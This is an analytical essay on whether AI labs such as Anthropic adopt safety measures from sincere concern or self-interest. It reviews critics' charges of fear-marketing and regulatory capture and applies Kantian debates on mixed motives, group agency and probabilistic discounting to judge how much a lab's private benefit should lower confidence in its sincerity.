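# Mixed motives and the unfalsifiable cynical reading of AI labs' safety conduct

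## The charge that AI labs' safety measures are self-interest

AI labs are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, which answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks for users. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The labs make money by selling access to their models, and their leaders also often warn publicly that the models could do grave harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned of AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioterrorism, economic disruption and systems that humans could struggle to control, as TechRadar reported in *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

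A safety measure is anything a lab does, or chooses not to do, with the stated aim of reducing harm from AI. Some measures limit the lab's own work. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public, citing the model's ability to find software flaws, and the company has also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Other measures limit what customers may do, such as Anthropic's ban on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Labs also publish reports on how criminals misuse their products, and they call for action by governments and other labs. Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law that requires leading developers to disclose more, as Leicht recounts in *Anthropic Against Itself*, and in 2026 it twice called for the industry to slow down.

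Several of these measures also bring the lab a private benefit, meaning a gain to the lab itself. A bank would rather buy from a supplier with a reputation for being careful. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* credited that reputation with helping Anthropic, then worth $183 billion, win over big business. Researchers who fear the technology may prefer an employer who fears it too. A law that requires audits is less of a burden for a firm with a compliance department than for a start-up, and a slower race benefits whichever lab is ahead. Hardly anyone disputes that such gains exist, but people disagree about what an outsider can conclude from them about why the lab acted.

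### What the critics allege

In April 2026 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that his rival Anthropic's launch of Mythos, with its dire warnings and short list of approved users, was "clearly incredible marketing". He likened it to announcing a bomb and then offering people "a bomb shelter for $100 million", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). Karolis Kaciulis, an engineer at the cybersecurity company Surfshark, also spoke of a "marketing move" when AI executives called for a slowdown that September. According to TechRadar, he thinks the threat to humanity is "fictional" and that talk of it distracts people from the scams and intimidation that AI already makes easier. Altman's accusation doesn't depend on the threat being fictional, since a real danger would make protection easier to sell.

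The charge extends to investors as well as customers. In *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Fudan University analysts point to the timing of Anthropic's warnings. The company filed confidentially for a stock-market listing on 1 June 2026, a week after raising money at a valuation of $965 billion. Three days after the filing, it published a report urging that the world have the option to pause frontier development. As evidence of danger, the report claimed that Anthropic's model Claude now wrote over 80% of the code the company merged, which an investor could also read as evidence of a good product. The analysts add that Amodei did not sign the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, when the company had no listing in prospect. The timing is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a lab whose models improve quickly becomes more valuable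 and, if its warnings are right, more dangerous at the same time. Fundraising and warnings would therefore tend to coincide whatever the motive.

A second group of critics accuses the labs of seeking regulatory capture, the bending of public rules to favour the firms they are supposed to restrain. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. He was reacting to an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House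 Target*, 2025).

Sacks's post did not explain how the capture would work. Ivan Sascha Sheehan, a professor of public affairs at the University of Baltimore, offered an explanation in February 2026, in RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest*. He argued that compliance costs, audits and licensing thresholds keep small entrants out and favour firms with large reserves, so that for a company of Anthropic's size strict regulation is "less a brake than a moat". Townhall's *Big AI’s Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (2026) argues that open-source models, which developers publish for anyone to download and alter, depend on there being no central gatekeeper, and that a law requiring one would make open development practically impossible. This would matter a good deal to Anthropic and OpenAI, whose best models are closed and whose cheaper competitors are often open.

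JD Vance, the US vice president, has made a vaguer version of the charge. On 14 September 2026 he told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about so many AI companies begging the government to regulate them, and that it struck him as "a bit of a Trojan horse". IANS noted in *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* that he named no company and did not say what any of them hoped to gain. Anyone who wants to test his suspicion must therefore first specify the alleged benefit. He was more pointed on the *All-In* podcast that week, saying "if you’re building Frankenstein, stop", and give the companies that ask for defensive tools what they ask for. This complaint is more about inconsistency than hidden gain, since a lab that thinks its own work is too dangerous can stop without a law requiring it to.

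Chinese state media have alleged that the labs want to protect a lead. The day after Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026, a *Global Times* editorial called it a "Cold War playbook" whose true agenda was "to attempt to curb China’s AI development", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). *China Daily* alleged that the aims were to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors keen on American AI, in a passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University focused on the company's own interests, telling the *Global Times* that cheap and capable Chinese open models threaten Anthropic's business and that Amodei wants restrictions to protect it. People's Daily republished the article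 as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

Amodei has argued publicly for extending America's lead over China in AI, so this is hardly a hidden agenda. His essay asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), and he wrote that such steps could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". He counts that lead as part of safety because he believes a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. A reader may find this belief wrong, or suspiciously convenient for an American company. It remains unclear whether Amodei would want the restrictions if they did nothing for Anthropic.

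Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, said that Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself because the veneer no longer served its interests. She was discussing a change in the company's safety policy, apparently the rewrite of February 2026, in remarks that the institute posted. "This is a strategic announcement to show that they’re open for business," she said. Her evidence is better than a mere coincidence of safety and profit, since she points to a commitment that Anthropic gave up when keeping it became expensive. It is still incomplete, because a lab might also abandon a rule after coming to think the rule did no good, and one would need to know which reason led to the change.

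These critics disagree with one another. Altman and Sacks think that alarm is good for Anthropic's business, while Khlaaf thinks that by 2026 the safety image had become a commercial handicap. Kaciulis thinks the great danger is imaginary, but Vance says that "there are obviously risks", and Chinese standards authorities have themselves warned that AI may develop beyond human control, as Tom's Hardware noted. So most of these critics also grant that there is some real danger for a sincere lab to worry about.

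### What the labs answer

Anthropic at first mostly played down its disagreement with Sacks. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei rebutted the charge a week later and aligned himself with Vance, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company, according to Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025). Anthropic's political agreement with its accusers is not evidence for or against the claim that its safety measures are self-interested.

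Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, gave a more interesting answer that December, when Steven Levy interviewed her on stage for WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. The audience knew Sacks's accusation, but she did not claim that safety was a sacrifice. "No one says 'we want a less safe product,'" she said, according to Briefly's digest of the article, which also reports that more than 300,000 start-ups, developers and companies use Claude. She also gave a reason unrelated to sales, saying that the company talks about risks so much because "we have to make the risks manageable" if the world is to get the benefits of AI.

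This openly concedes the private benefit. Business customers pay for a model that makes few errors, leaks no data and resists misuse, but it is much less clear that any customer pays for a lab to withhold a model or to delay the next one by six months. Khlaaf says that Anthropic, from its first safety policy, has attended too much to future catastrophe and too little to everyday chatbot errors. If she is right, the company has put its effort into the kind of safety that buyers have the least direct reason to reward, though they might still reward it indirectly, through the brand.

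Dario Amodei has said something close to the opposite of what his sister said. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and made things "even harder for ourselves" with safety work that he thinks exceeds what other companies do, as Fortune (2026) reported. Both statements can be true, since safety may pay overall and over years while particular measures cost money this quarter. But making both claims is also convenient for a company, because it can present a profitable measure as proof that the market rewards virtue and an expensive one as proof that the company is virtuous.

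Anthropic connects self-interest and safety through the idea of a "race to the top". "You can't really fight the market head-on," Dario Amodei said in a magazine profile that Readwise excerpts. Anthropic plans instead to show that powerful AI can be built responsibly, and so draw competitors along. On this plan the private benefit helps safety, because rivals will copy a practice that wins customers and ignore one that ruins the lab that introduced it. Anthropic's reply to Vance's "stop" also depends on what rivals would do. According to the Fudan analysts' summary, Anthropic argued in its June report that a lab that pauses alone falls behind while the others carry on, and achieves much less than a joint pause would.

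Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy and thinks that Anthropic has taken on too many political roles, defends it against the charge of fear-mongering. Someone who believes that a technology is dangerous will expect more information about it to strengthen the case for regulation, and will want to publish that information. A worried and honest company would therefore behave in the way that Sacks took for a regulatory capture strategy. Leicht does not claim to have ruled out calculation. He sees Anthropic's distance from the Trump administration as a principled commitment, but adds that it could also be a long-term bet on a political backlash.

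### From benefit to insincerity

There are three possible explanations for any safety measure a lab takes. The sincere account is that the lab acted because of the danger and would not have done so for the private benefit alone. The strategic account is that the lab acted for the private benefit and would not have done so without it. The mixed account is that both the danger and the private benefit moved the lab. The lab may profit from the measure under all three accounts, including the sincere one.

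Many of the critics rely, with varying openness, on the following inference:

1. The measure benefits the lab.
2. Therefore the lab took it for the benefit.
3. Therefore the lab's stated reason is insincere.

The first line is often true and usually easy to check. The second is an inference from the measure's effect to the motive behind it, but people foresee and welcome many effects that were not their reasons for acting. The third rests on the assumption that a lab motivated by profit cannot also have been motivated by danger, which rules out mixed motives without an argument.

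Not every critic makes the full charge. Sheehan observes that altruism and strategic interest line up "a bit too neatly", allows that Anthropic "may well be more earnest" than others, and concludes only that its conduct deserves scrutiny, which is hard to fault. The *Global Times* skips to the third line of the argument, claiming that there is a true agenda behind the stated one. Khlaaf does not depend on the inference in the same way, because she also cites what Anthropic did when its interests changed.

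The inference from benefit to motive also applies to the critics who make it. Altman competes with Anthropic for customers. Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, as Gizmodo noted when he took up the cause of start-ups. The *Global Times* belongs to the Communist Party's own press group, and *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (ABC Color, 2026) notes that Beijing answers criticism of its military spending with much the same story of American containment. Each of them gains if the public distrusts Anthropic. Saying that Sacks's portfolio explains his opinion would be a poor refutation of it. A critic who agrees needs more than the fact that a lab benefits from its safety measures to show that it adopted them out of self-interest.

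The claims so far have mostly concerned one measure or one company's campaign. Whether Anthropic restricted Mythos in order to advertise it, for instance, depends on the facts about one decision: who made it, what they knew, what they gave up and what else they might have done. The cynical reading is the much broader claim that self-interest explains every safety measure by any AI lab. Proof that one measure was a sales trick would support it only slightly, and a single sincere measure would refute it. Its defenders often argue in general terms that competition turns every lab into a profit-maximizer, without examining individual decisions.

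The Fudan analysts treat Anthropic's limits on military use, its misuse reports, the restriction of Mythos and the call for a pause as parts of one strategy to build a safety narrative that strengthens the company's market position. Qi goes further in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), a *Global Times* article that attributes the same motive, protecting a technological lead, to American executives who want to slow down and American officials who refuse to. If both positions count as evidence of protectionism, it is hard to see what a lab could ask for that would not. Yet Qi also quotes a claim that events could contradict, from the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua: "No company will actually slow down."

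## Mixed motives in a person and in a company

Two people can agree about what a lab did and what it gained, and still disagree about whether it was sincere. What divides them is usually a belief about what the lab would have done in a different situation. Suppose a man visits his rich aunt in hospital every week. He is fond of her, and he is also in her will. To find out why he visits, one would ask whether he would still come if she had nothing to leave, and whether he would still come if he did not care about her. The same questions apply to a lab's safety measure:

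1. Would the lab still have acted without the private benefit?
2. Would it still have acted without its concern for safety?

The answers give four cases, one more than the three accounts, because a lab can have mixed motives in two ways. Either motive would have been enough alone, in which case the act is overdetermined, or neither would have been enough and the lab acts only because it has both. The labs in the table are invented. Each has withheld a dangerous model, and its "concern" is the most money it would give up to avoid the danger.

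| Case | Acts without the private benefit? | Acts without the concern for safety? | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Yes | No | Concern of $50 million. Withholding the model loses $30 million in sales and gains $10 million through a better reputation. |
| Strategic | No | Yes | Concern of $5 million. Withholding loses $30 million and gains $40 million. |
| Overdetermined | Yes | Yes | Concern of $50 million. Withholding loses $30 million and gains $40 million. |
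| Each motive needed | No | No | Concern of $50 million. Withholding loses $80 million and gains $40 million. |

A lab in the table withholds its model when its concern and its private benefit together exceed the sales it loses. If it had only one of these motives, that one would have to exceed the lost sales by itself. In the last row, the motives are worth $50 million and $40 million, so together they exceed the $80 million in lost sales, but neither does alone. Real motives probably don't add up this neatly, and no lab assigns a dollar value to its concern.

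Three of the four labs care equally about the danger. They fall in different rows only because they differ in how much money they gain or lose by withholding the model. A lab with mixed motives can therefore be as worried as a purely sincere one. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, for example, reads Anthropic as both sincere and self-serving.

Answering the second question requires supposing only that the lab itself is unconcerned about the danger. Its customers and regulators still worry about it, so the lab could profit from looking careful.

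### Kant's shopkeeper and the problem of overdetermination

Philosophers have mostly discussed these cases as a problem in Immanuel Kant's ethics. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant described a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers a fair price because cheating them would be bad for business. The shopkeeper does the right thing, but Kant denied that the act has moral worth, roughly meaning that she earns no moral credit for it. One reason is that the profit motive leads to honesty only in some circumstances. Simmons points out in *Kant on Moral Worth* (1989) that the shopkeeper may start to cheat once she has cornered the market.

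Kant's other example is harder to accept. A man enjoys helping people until a great sorrow leaves him with no feeling for anyone. He makes himself help anyway because it is his duty, and Kant says that his action now has genuine moral worth for the first time. Many readers concluded that for Kant, enjoying a good deed spoils it. The poet Friedrich Schiller mocked this idea in verses, quoted by Simmons, about a man who likes helping his friends and is told that he had better try to despise them first. According to the Pomona College course notes on this debate, most people have several reasons for most of what they do. On this reading of Kant, then, hardly anyone would earn moral credit for anything.

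Richard Henson tried to defend Kant in 1979 by distinguishing two kinds of moral credit. Gary Banham retraces the argument in *Richard Henson and Kant on Moral Worth* (2011). A "fitness report" certifies that a person was in good moral condition when she acted. She earns it if respect for duty was present and would have been enough by itself, whatever else she wanted. A "battle citation" honours a victory, and she earns it only if respect for duty prevailed without help from any other motive. Henson thought Kant had battle citations in mind in the *Groundwork* and fitness reports in the later *Doctrine of Virtue*. He added that nobody has a duty to earn a battle citation, because earning one requires a situation nobody should wish to be in.

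The sincere lab and the overdetermined lab in the table would both earn a fitness report. A critic who believes in a lab's concern only when safety loses it money is asking for something closer to a battle citation. But a lab that never has to choose between safety and money may be just as concerned about safety as a lab that does. The critic's demand is still understandable, because outsiders can more easily observe a lab resisting temptation than tell whether it would.

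Barbara Herman objected in 1981 that a motive can be sufficient through luck. Suppose that a year later the overdetermined lab has another dangerous model, and that withholding it would again gain $40 million but lose $200 million in sales. The lab cares as much as it did before, but it releases the model. Its concern was enough the first time only because withholding the model happened to cost little. If a fitness report requires only that a motive be sufficient in the circumstances of the day, the lab gets credit for a favourable market.

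A stricter test would require a concern that would prevail whether the other motives helped or opposed it. According to Banham's *Barbara Herman and Kant on Moral Worth* (2011), Herman thought that this test turns the fitness report into another battle citation and confuses the worth of one act with the virtue of the person, who might act well today and fail under greater pressure. Nicol (2000), in *The Fate of Overdetermined Actions in Barbara Herman's Analysis*, draws two conditions from Herman's discussion. The right act must result from the agent's concern for duty and not from accident, and a failure in other circumstances must not cancel the credit for this act.

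The second condition is relevant to Heidy Khlaaf's criticism of Anthropic, which is based on the company giving up a safety commitment when keeping it became expensive. If Herman is right, giving up the commitment might show the limits of the company's concern for safety without showing that the commitment was a pretence.

Herman proposes that an act has moral worth when duty is the person's primary motive, the one she actually acted on. She may have other incentives, as long as they aren't her reasons for doing her duty. In most of life, duty is what Herman calls a limiting condition. The Pomona notes compare it to thrift. A thrifty buyer who wants an expensive car will give it up if a cheaper one does the job as well. Thrift didn't make her want a car, but it limits which one she buys. Unlike thrift, duty can also move a person by itself.

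A lab could pursue revenue in nearly everything it does, but ask of each model whether releasing it would be too dangerous, and hold it back when the answer is yes. This is a more natural picture of a well-run company than one in which every decision comes from duty. An outsider would learn very little from evidence that such a lab wants money. Useful evidence would show whether the safety check ever changes a decision.

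Nicol and Noa Latham both object to Herman's proposal. Nicol distinguishes weak overdetermination, in which someone acts from duty while other inclinations are also present, from strong overdetermination, in which the person counts both duty and something else as reasons. Herman's answer works for the weak kind, but Herman gives no credit to an act of the strong kind, because one of the reasons for it is nonmoral. Nicol finds this as odd as the result Schiller mocked, since a greedy shopkeeper who is grudgingly fair earns credit and a kindly one who acts from both duty and affection does not. Latham, as Ferguson reports in *Kant on Duty in the Groundwork*, doubts that a person can have several motives for an act and be moved by only one.

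For a company, Nicol's distinction has at least a practical use. The overdetermination is weak if the people who withheld a model knew that press coverage would be favorable but gave this no weight, and strong if someone listed the expected publicity on a slide as a reason to withhold it. Minutes and emails could in principle show which it was, although outsiders seldom get to read them.

Some recent philosophers hold that more than one kind of motive can give an act moral worth. Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, argue that an act's moral worth can depend both on wanting to do what is right and on caring about whatever makes it right, such as another person's well-being. They support this with a case in which three people each reveal a friend's embarrassing secret. Cecile wants attention, Sebastian wants to humiliate the friend, and Isabelle wants attention but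 also wants to do something wrong because it is wrong. Sebastian and Isabelle both seem worse than Cecile, Sebastian for his cruelty and Isabelle for wanting to do wrong. If both sorts of motive can add to blame, Tal and Tierney reason, both can probably affect praise. Isserow (2020), in *Moral Worth*, also argues that two sorts of moral motive are grounds for praise.

Profit is still not a moral motive. Tal and Tierney's professor who extends her students' deadlines only to get good evaluations does the right thing by accident, and so does a lab that withholds a model only to impress banks. Chan's *The Moral Worth of Mixed Actions* (2025) is more relevant to a lab that wants both safety and customers. He argues that an act can have moral worth even when its good motives would not have been enough to prompt it. He would weigh the goodness of all the motives against the badness of all of them,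 considering what each motive aims at and how strong it is. On this view, the lab in the last row of the table could deserve some credit, even though its concern for safety would not have been enough without market pressure. Wanting customers is hardly wicked, so that motive may not count much against the lab.

### From benefit to insincerity, step by step

A selfish motive differs from an ulterior one. In *Ulterior Motives and Moral Injury in War*, Bazargan-Forward (2023) imagines leaders who send an army to stop a genocide abroad. They say their reasons are humanitarian, but their real reason is that they expect the war to give financiers access to natural resources, and the financiers to pay for their re-election. Their motive is ulterior, he explains, because they intentionally misreport their reasons for acting. If they admitted they were fighting for campaign money, they would be just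 as selfish but would have no ulterior motive.

Leaders may also want both to stop the genocide and to win the election. For these cases, Bazargan-Forward proposes asking whether they would still order the intervention if they knew it would neither advance nor hinder their political ambitions. If not, the ulterior motive was necessary to their decision.

He calls this test a rule of thumb and concedes that it fails in cases of overdetermination, where either reason alone would have led to war. Leaders in such cases pass even if they lied about wanting the campaign money. Passing then shows that the humanitarian reason was sufficient, but not that the leaders were honest about their reasons.

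An overdetermined act can also hide which motive produced it. Simmons describes a parent who feeds her child out of love but would do it from duty if the love ever failed. She passes a test for duty even though she acts from love. Likewise, a lab might be ready to withhold a model for safety's sake but actually withhold it because the sales team asked. The answers to the two questions show what a lab is disposed to do, but to learn which motive it acted on, one has to look at how the people in charge reached the decision.

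When applied to labs, the test also has a defect unrelated to overdetermination, which is that it removes both the gain and the harm an act would bring to the agent's interests. Every lab in the table would pass, including the strategic one, because even a $5 million concern is enough when withholding a model costs nothing. A more demanding test, like the one in the table, removes the reputational gain but keeps the lost sales. Someone who claims that a lab "would have done it anyway" should therefore say how much in lost sales the lab would have accepted.

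Even the sincere lab in the table gained $10 million from its safety measure, though it lost $30 million, so the gain alone is very weak evidence that a lab is insincere. The gain can also only have been a motive if the lab expected it when it decided, which rules out publicity that nobody foresaw.

The next step is to conclude that the lab acted for the benefit. That is true of the strategic lab, false of the sincere one, and only half of the explanation for the other two. All four labs in the table benefited, so an outsider can't tell from the benefit alone which one he is looking at.

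The last step infers that a lab's stated reason is insincere because the lab acted for the benefit. This inference overlooks mixed motives, and it can fail even for a strategic lab. A lab that said it was withholding a model to please its banking customers would be acting from self-interest, but its stated reason would be sincere.

Labs don't write such announcements. They usually mention the danger and leave out the commercial benefit, and whether this misleads people depends on how they use the information. Someone who hears that a lab withheld a model because it was dangerous will expect the lab to withhold the next dangerous model too, even if the newspapers have lost interest. If the lab is sincere or its act was overdetermined, that expectation will be right as long as the cost doesn't rise too far. If the lab needed both motives, the expectation will be wrong even though the lab said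 nothing false, because the lab left out the benefit, which was the fact this person most needed.

Bazargan-Forward is stricter. He writes that a government with mixed motives "still has an ulterior motive", even though its humanitarian reason is genuine. But his definition requires an intention to misrepresent, and Anthropic can hardly be concealing the general fact that caution is good for its business when Daniela Amodei openly says that the market rewards safety. Her remark still doesn't show how much the expected publicity mattered in a particular decision, such as the one about Mythos.

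A lab that claims to have made a sacrifice has more to prove, because it is claiming that the measure was a net loss. If the lab gained at least as much from the measure as it lost, the claim is misleading, no matter how worried the lab was about safety.

### Whose motive a company's motive is

Unlike a single person, a lab has founders, employees, a board and investors, who may want different things. In a comparison of how OpenAI and Anthropic are set up, jeanne-s (2026) writes that the founders of both companies believe that AI could lead to catastrophe and that labs should answer to society. The founders also needed enormous investments, which a profit-making company can get more easily. Both companies therefore adopted unusual governance structures to balance investors' interests with the benefit of humanity. Each company thus had both safety and commercial motives from early on, but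 partly in different people.

The people who run a company also change. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. Fan and Nguyen, in an article for a Harvard law journal, treat the board before his firing and the board after his return as separate subjects. A statement about what "OpenAI" wanted in 2023 may not describe anyone who makes decisions there now.

Bazargan-Forward's argument about soldiers suggests that knowing a lab's safety researchers are sincere may help less than one would think. He divides action into deliberating and carrying out. When a captain orders a pilot to bomb a munitions factory, the captain does the deliberating and the pilot carries out his decision. If the captain secretly wants to kill the villagers who live nearby, killing them is part of the purpose of the pilot's mission, even though she only means to destroy the factory.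 People with authority confer their purposes on those who obey them, whatever the subordinates privately want. Bazargan-Forward extends this to civilian work using Bernard Williams's story of George, a pacifist who is offered a job making chemical weapons.

By the same reasoning, a researcher who tests models because she fears them may be serving a publicity campaign, if her managers fund the tests for publicity. She can honestly report her own motive without knowing theirs. The comparison with a soldier has limits, because an employee can resign more easily, and researchers at a lab often propose the measures that their managers later approve. When they do, they take part in the deliberation and their reasons count.

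Philosophers disagree about whether a company has motives of its own. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), argue that a group can be an agent if its organisation lets it form beliefs and aims and act on them fairly consistently. They also argue that such a group's beliefs don't always match those of most of its members. Suppose three directors agree to withhold a model only if it is dangerous and the company can afford the loss. Ada thinks both conditions hold. Ben thinks the model is dangerous but the company can't afford the loss. Carla thinks the company can afford the loss but the model is harmless. A majority thinks each condition holds, but a majority also opposes withholding the model. If the board votes on the two conditions separately and follows the result, it will withhold the model for a reason that only Ada accepts.

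A company's decision rules affect how its members' motives combine. On a board of five, two directors might vote to withhold a model because they fear it and two because they expect good publicity, while one votes against. If either motive were removed, the measure would get only two votes and fail. The company therefore belongs in the bottom row of the table, where each motive was needed, although no director had mixed motives. If a safety committee and a marketing committee could each withhold a model without the other's consent, the same people with the same wishes would produce an overdetermined decision, since either motive would be enough.

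These examples mention only people, votes and rules, so even someone who thinks that talk of a company's motives is only shorthand can accept them. They show that to judge whether a company was sincere, one needs to know who could have stopped the measure and what would have made them stop it. It isn't enough to know that a founder was sincere or that the marketing department was delighted.

### Selection for profit

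Some critics think such details hardly matter, because competition determines what a lab can do regardless of what its people want. The forum post *Analogies between scaling labs and misaligned superintelligent AI* credits the major labs with strong safety cultures in many respects, but argues that they have an alignment problem much like that of an AI system whose goals have diverged from its makers' wishes.

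In *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance*, a newsletter post that The Nonlinear Library also released as a podcast in July 2024, Hermle argues that economic pressure forces AI labs to behave like profit-maximizers or drop out. A lab that wants to influence how AI develops has to stay among the companies with the most capable models, which takes more computing power than it can pay for itself. The technology companies and large investors who can pay have to justify the expense, and they won't risk billions on a lab that might refuse to release a model for altruistic reasons when they could back a less scrupulous one. Hermle cites the attempt to remove Altman, after which Microsoft came close to taking over most of OpenAI's computing power and staff within hours. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board at the time, which suggests to him that the board mattered little.

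Hermle accepts that profit and safety often go together, but he expects them to conflict in a close race, when being first is worth more than being careful, and over laws that bind companies. He therefore advises treating the labs' policy proposals as ordinary corporate lobbying and putting little trust in the safety rules that labs write for themselves, since they can drop these rules when they become inconvenient.

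The word "maximizer" is the weakest part of this argument. Investors need to expect a good return, not the largest possible one, and they can't inspect every decision. A lab that many investors are competing to fund can probably be much more cautious than a struggling one. The argument applies much more strongly to a precaution that would make a lab lose its place at the frontier than to one that would delay it by a few weeks.

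Research output only partly supports the idea that business interests crowd out safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that commercial incentives increasingly shape what the leading AI companies study, and that only academic researchers still work on ethics and bias in language models. We would expect this if companies neglected work that doesn't sell. But only 4% of the corporate papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion and misinformation, compared with 6% of the academic ones. Academics have no models to sell, yet they neglect these areas almost as much, so the shortage must have other causes too.

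Even if the structural argument were entirely right, everyone at the labs could still be sincere. Imagine a hundred labs whose founders all fear AI and want to reduce the danger. Fifty think a lab should stop when its models become too dangerous, whatever the consequences. The other fifty think the world is safer with careful people at the frontier, so a lab must keep up. Investors fund the second group. Ten years later the first fifty labs have closed, and every remaining lab does roughly what profit requires, although nobody there has lied or had a change of heart.

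The philosopher Elliott Sober used a classroom to illustrate this kind of explanation. If a school admits only children who can read, its admissions rule explains why the room is full of readers, but not why any particular child can read. Similarly, the need for profit might explain why the surviving labs are the ones that can afford safety, even if each lab tests its models because it fears them. A critic who says labs end up doing what is profitable and a founder who says she acts out of fear can both be right.

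Hermle writes that nobody in a lab's policy team needs to be malicious or self-serving for the mechanism to work. He thinks it operates within labs as well as by selecting among them. Executives can veto a proposal or underfund a project, and employees may practise "anticipatory obedience", avoiding ideas that would put them in conflict with an employer who controls their salary, their shares and their chance to influence AI from the inside. Someone who does this knowingly is no longer fully candid, though after some years she may do it without realising.

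### Convenient beliefs

A convenient belief is one that a person holds sincerely, but partly because it suits her interests. The belief that the world is safer with careful people at the frontier is a likely example, since it suits anyone who wants to run a frontier lab. The fifty surviving founders may have reached it by weighing the evidence. Some may also have come to believe it because the alternative was to close the company, and they would defend it with the same arguments and just as sincerely.

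Neither test in this section reliably detects convenient beliefs. A founder who holds one is not misreporting her reasons, so by Bazargan-Forward's definition she has no ulterior motive. The answer to the two questions depends on when one imagines the private benefit being removed. If it vanished tomorrow, she would probably go on acting on her belief for some time, and her lab would count as sincere. If it had never existed, she might not have formed the belief. The benefit has already influenced what she thinks is dangerous or wise before she considers how to act.

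A convenient belief may still be true, but the founder's word is weaker evidence for it, because she might have come to believe it even if it were false. This is so even if she is sincere, so outsiders have to judge the belief by arguments and facts that don't depend on her.

Labs' claims about safety differ in how convenient they are for the labs. Believing that its models are dangerous can help a lab attract attention and careful customers, but it can also attract regulators and drive away staff who don't want to build something dangerous. Believing that it should be the one to build them has almost no drawback for the lab. Dario Amodei's fear of a Chinese lead also suits his company, Anthropic, though many people who own no part of it share that fear.

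The critics' beliefs can be convenient too. Altman and Sacks may both be entirely sincere, and their accusations may be correct, but neither had much reason to look hard for evidence against those accusations.

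## How far a private benefit should lower confidence in sincerity

Discounting means lowering one's confidence in one cause after learning that another cause was present. *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another* (Khemlani and Oppenheimer, 2010) introduces it with the example of a woman who installs an automatic sprinkler, finds her lawn wet the next morning and assumes that the sprinkler worked. When she reads that it rained overnight, she becomes less sure. The rain didn't make the sprinkler less likely to work, but it made the wet grass poor evidence that it did.

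People who learn that a lab gained from a safety measure have reason to be less confident that the lab adopted it out of concern about the danger. How much less confident they should be depends on a few quantities, as an invented example shows.

### The arithmetic of discounting

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 labs that could each take a certain safety measure, 400 are sincerely concerned about the danger. Half of the concerned labs and half of the unconcerned labs stand to gain from the measure. Each motive, when present, independently leads a lab to take the measure with probability 0.8, and labs never take it for any other reason. A lab with both motives fails to act with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so it acts with probability 0.96.

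| Does the lab have the concern? | Does it stand to gain? | Number of labs | Number that take the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 200 | 192 |
| Yes | No | 200 | 160 |
| No | Yes | 300 | 240 |
| No | No | 300 | 0 |

An outsider who knows nothing about a particular lab should give it a 0.40 chance of being concerned. If the lab takes the measure, the probability rises to 0.59, because 352 of the 592 labs that took it are concerned. If the outsider then learns that the lab stood to gain, the probability falls to 0.44, because only 192 of the 432 labs that took the measure and stood to gain are concerned.

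Learning about the gain undoes most of the increase in probability that came from the measure, but in this example it can't push the probability below 0.40. Half of the concerned labs and half of the unconcerned ones stood to gain, so the gain by itself isn't evidence for or against concern. A private benefit of this kind only makes the measure weaker evidence of sincerity, because an unconcerned lab would probably have taken the measure too.

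On these assumptions, a critic who concludes from "this was good for business" that "they don't mean it" has gone too far. But once the lab's defenders know about the benefit, they can't keep citing the measure as strong evidence of concern, because 0.44 is barely higher than their confidence before the lab acted.

The size of the benefit matters too. If the gain were so large that every lab with a chance at it took the measure, the probability would return to exactly 0.40. If the gain would tempt only half of the unconcerned labs that stood to benefit, the probability would fall only to 0.55. A critic who points out that a lab got some good press therefore also needs to show that the press would have been worth the lost sales to a lab that didn't care about the danger.

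If the outsider learned instead that the lab had nothing to gain, he could be certain of its concern, because all 160 labs that took the measure with nothing to gain were concerned. An outsider can never be this certain about real labs. They also act because of laws, insurers, imitation or error, and they may have something to gain that nobody outside can see.

### Why the mixed account gains ground

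The probability that the lab had a sincere concern is 0.44. The probability that this concern influenced the lab's action is lower, because some concerned labs acted only for the private benefit.

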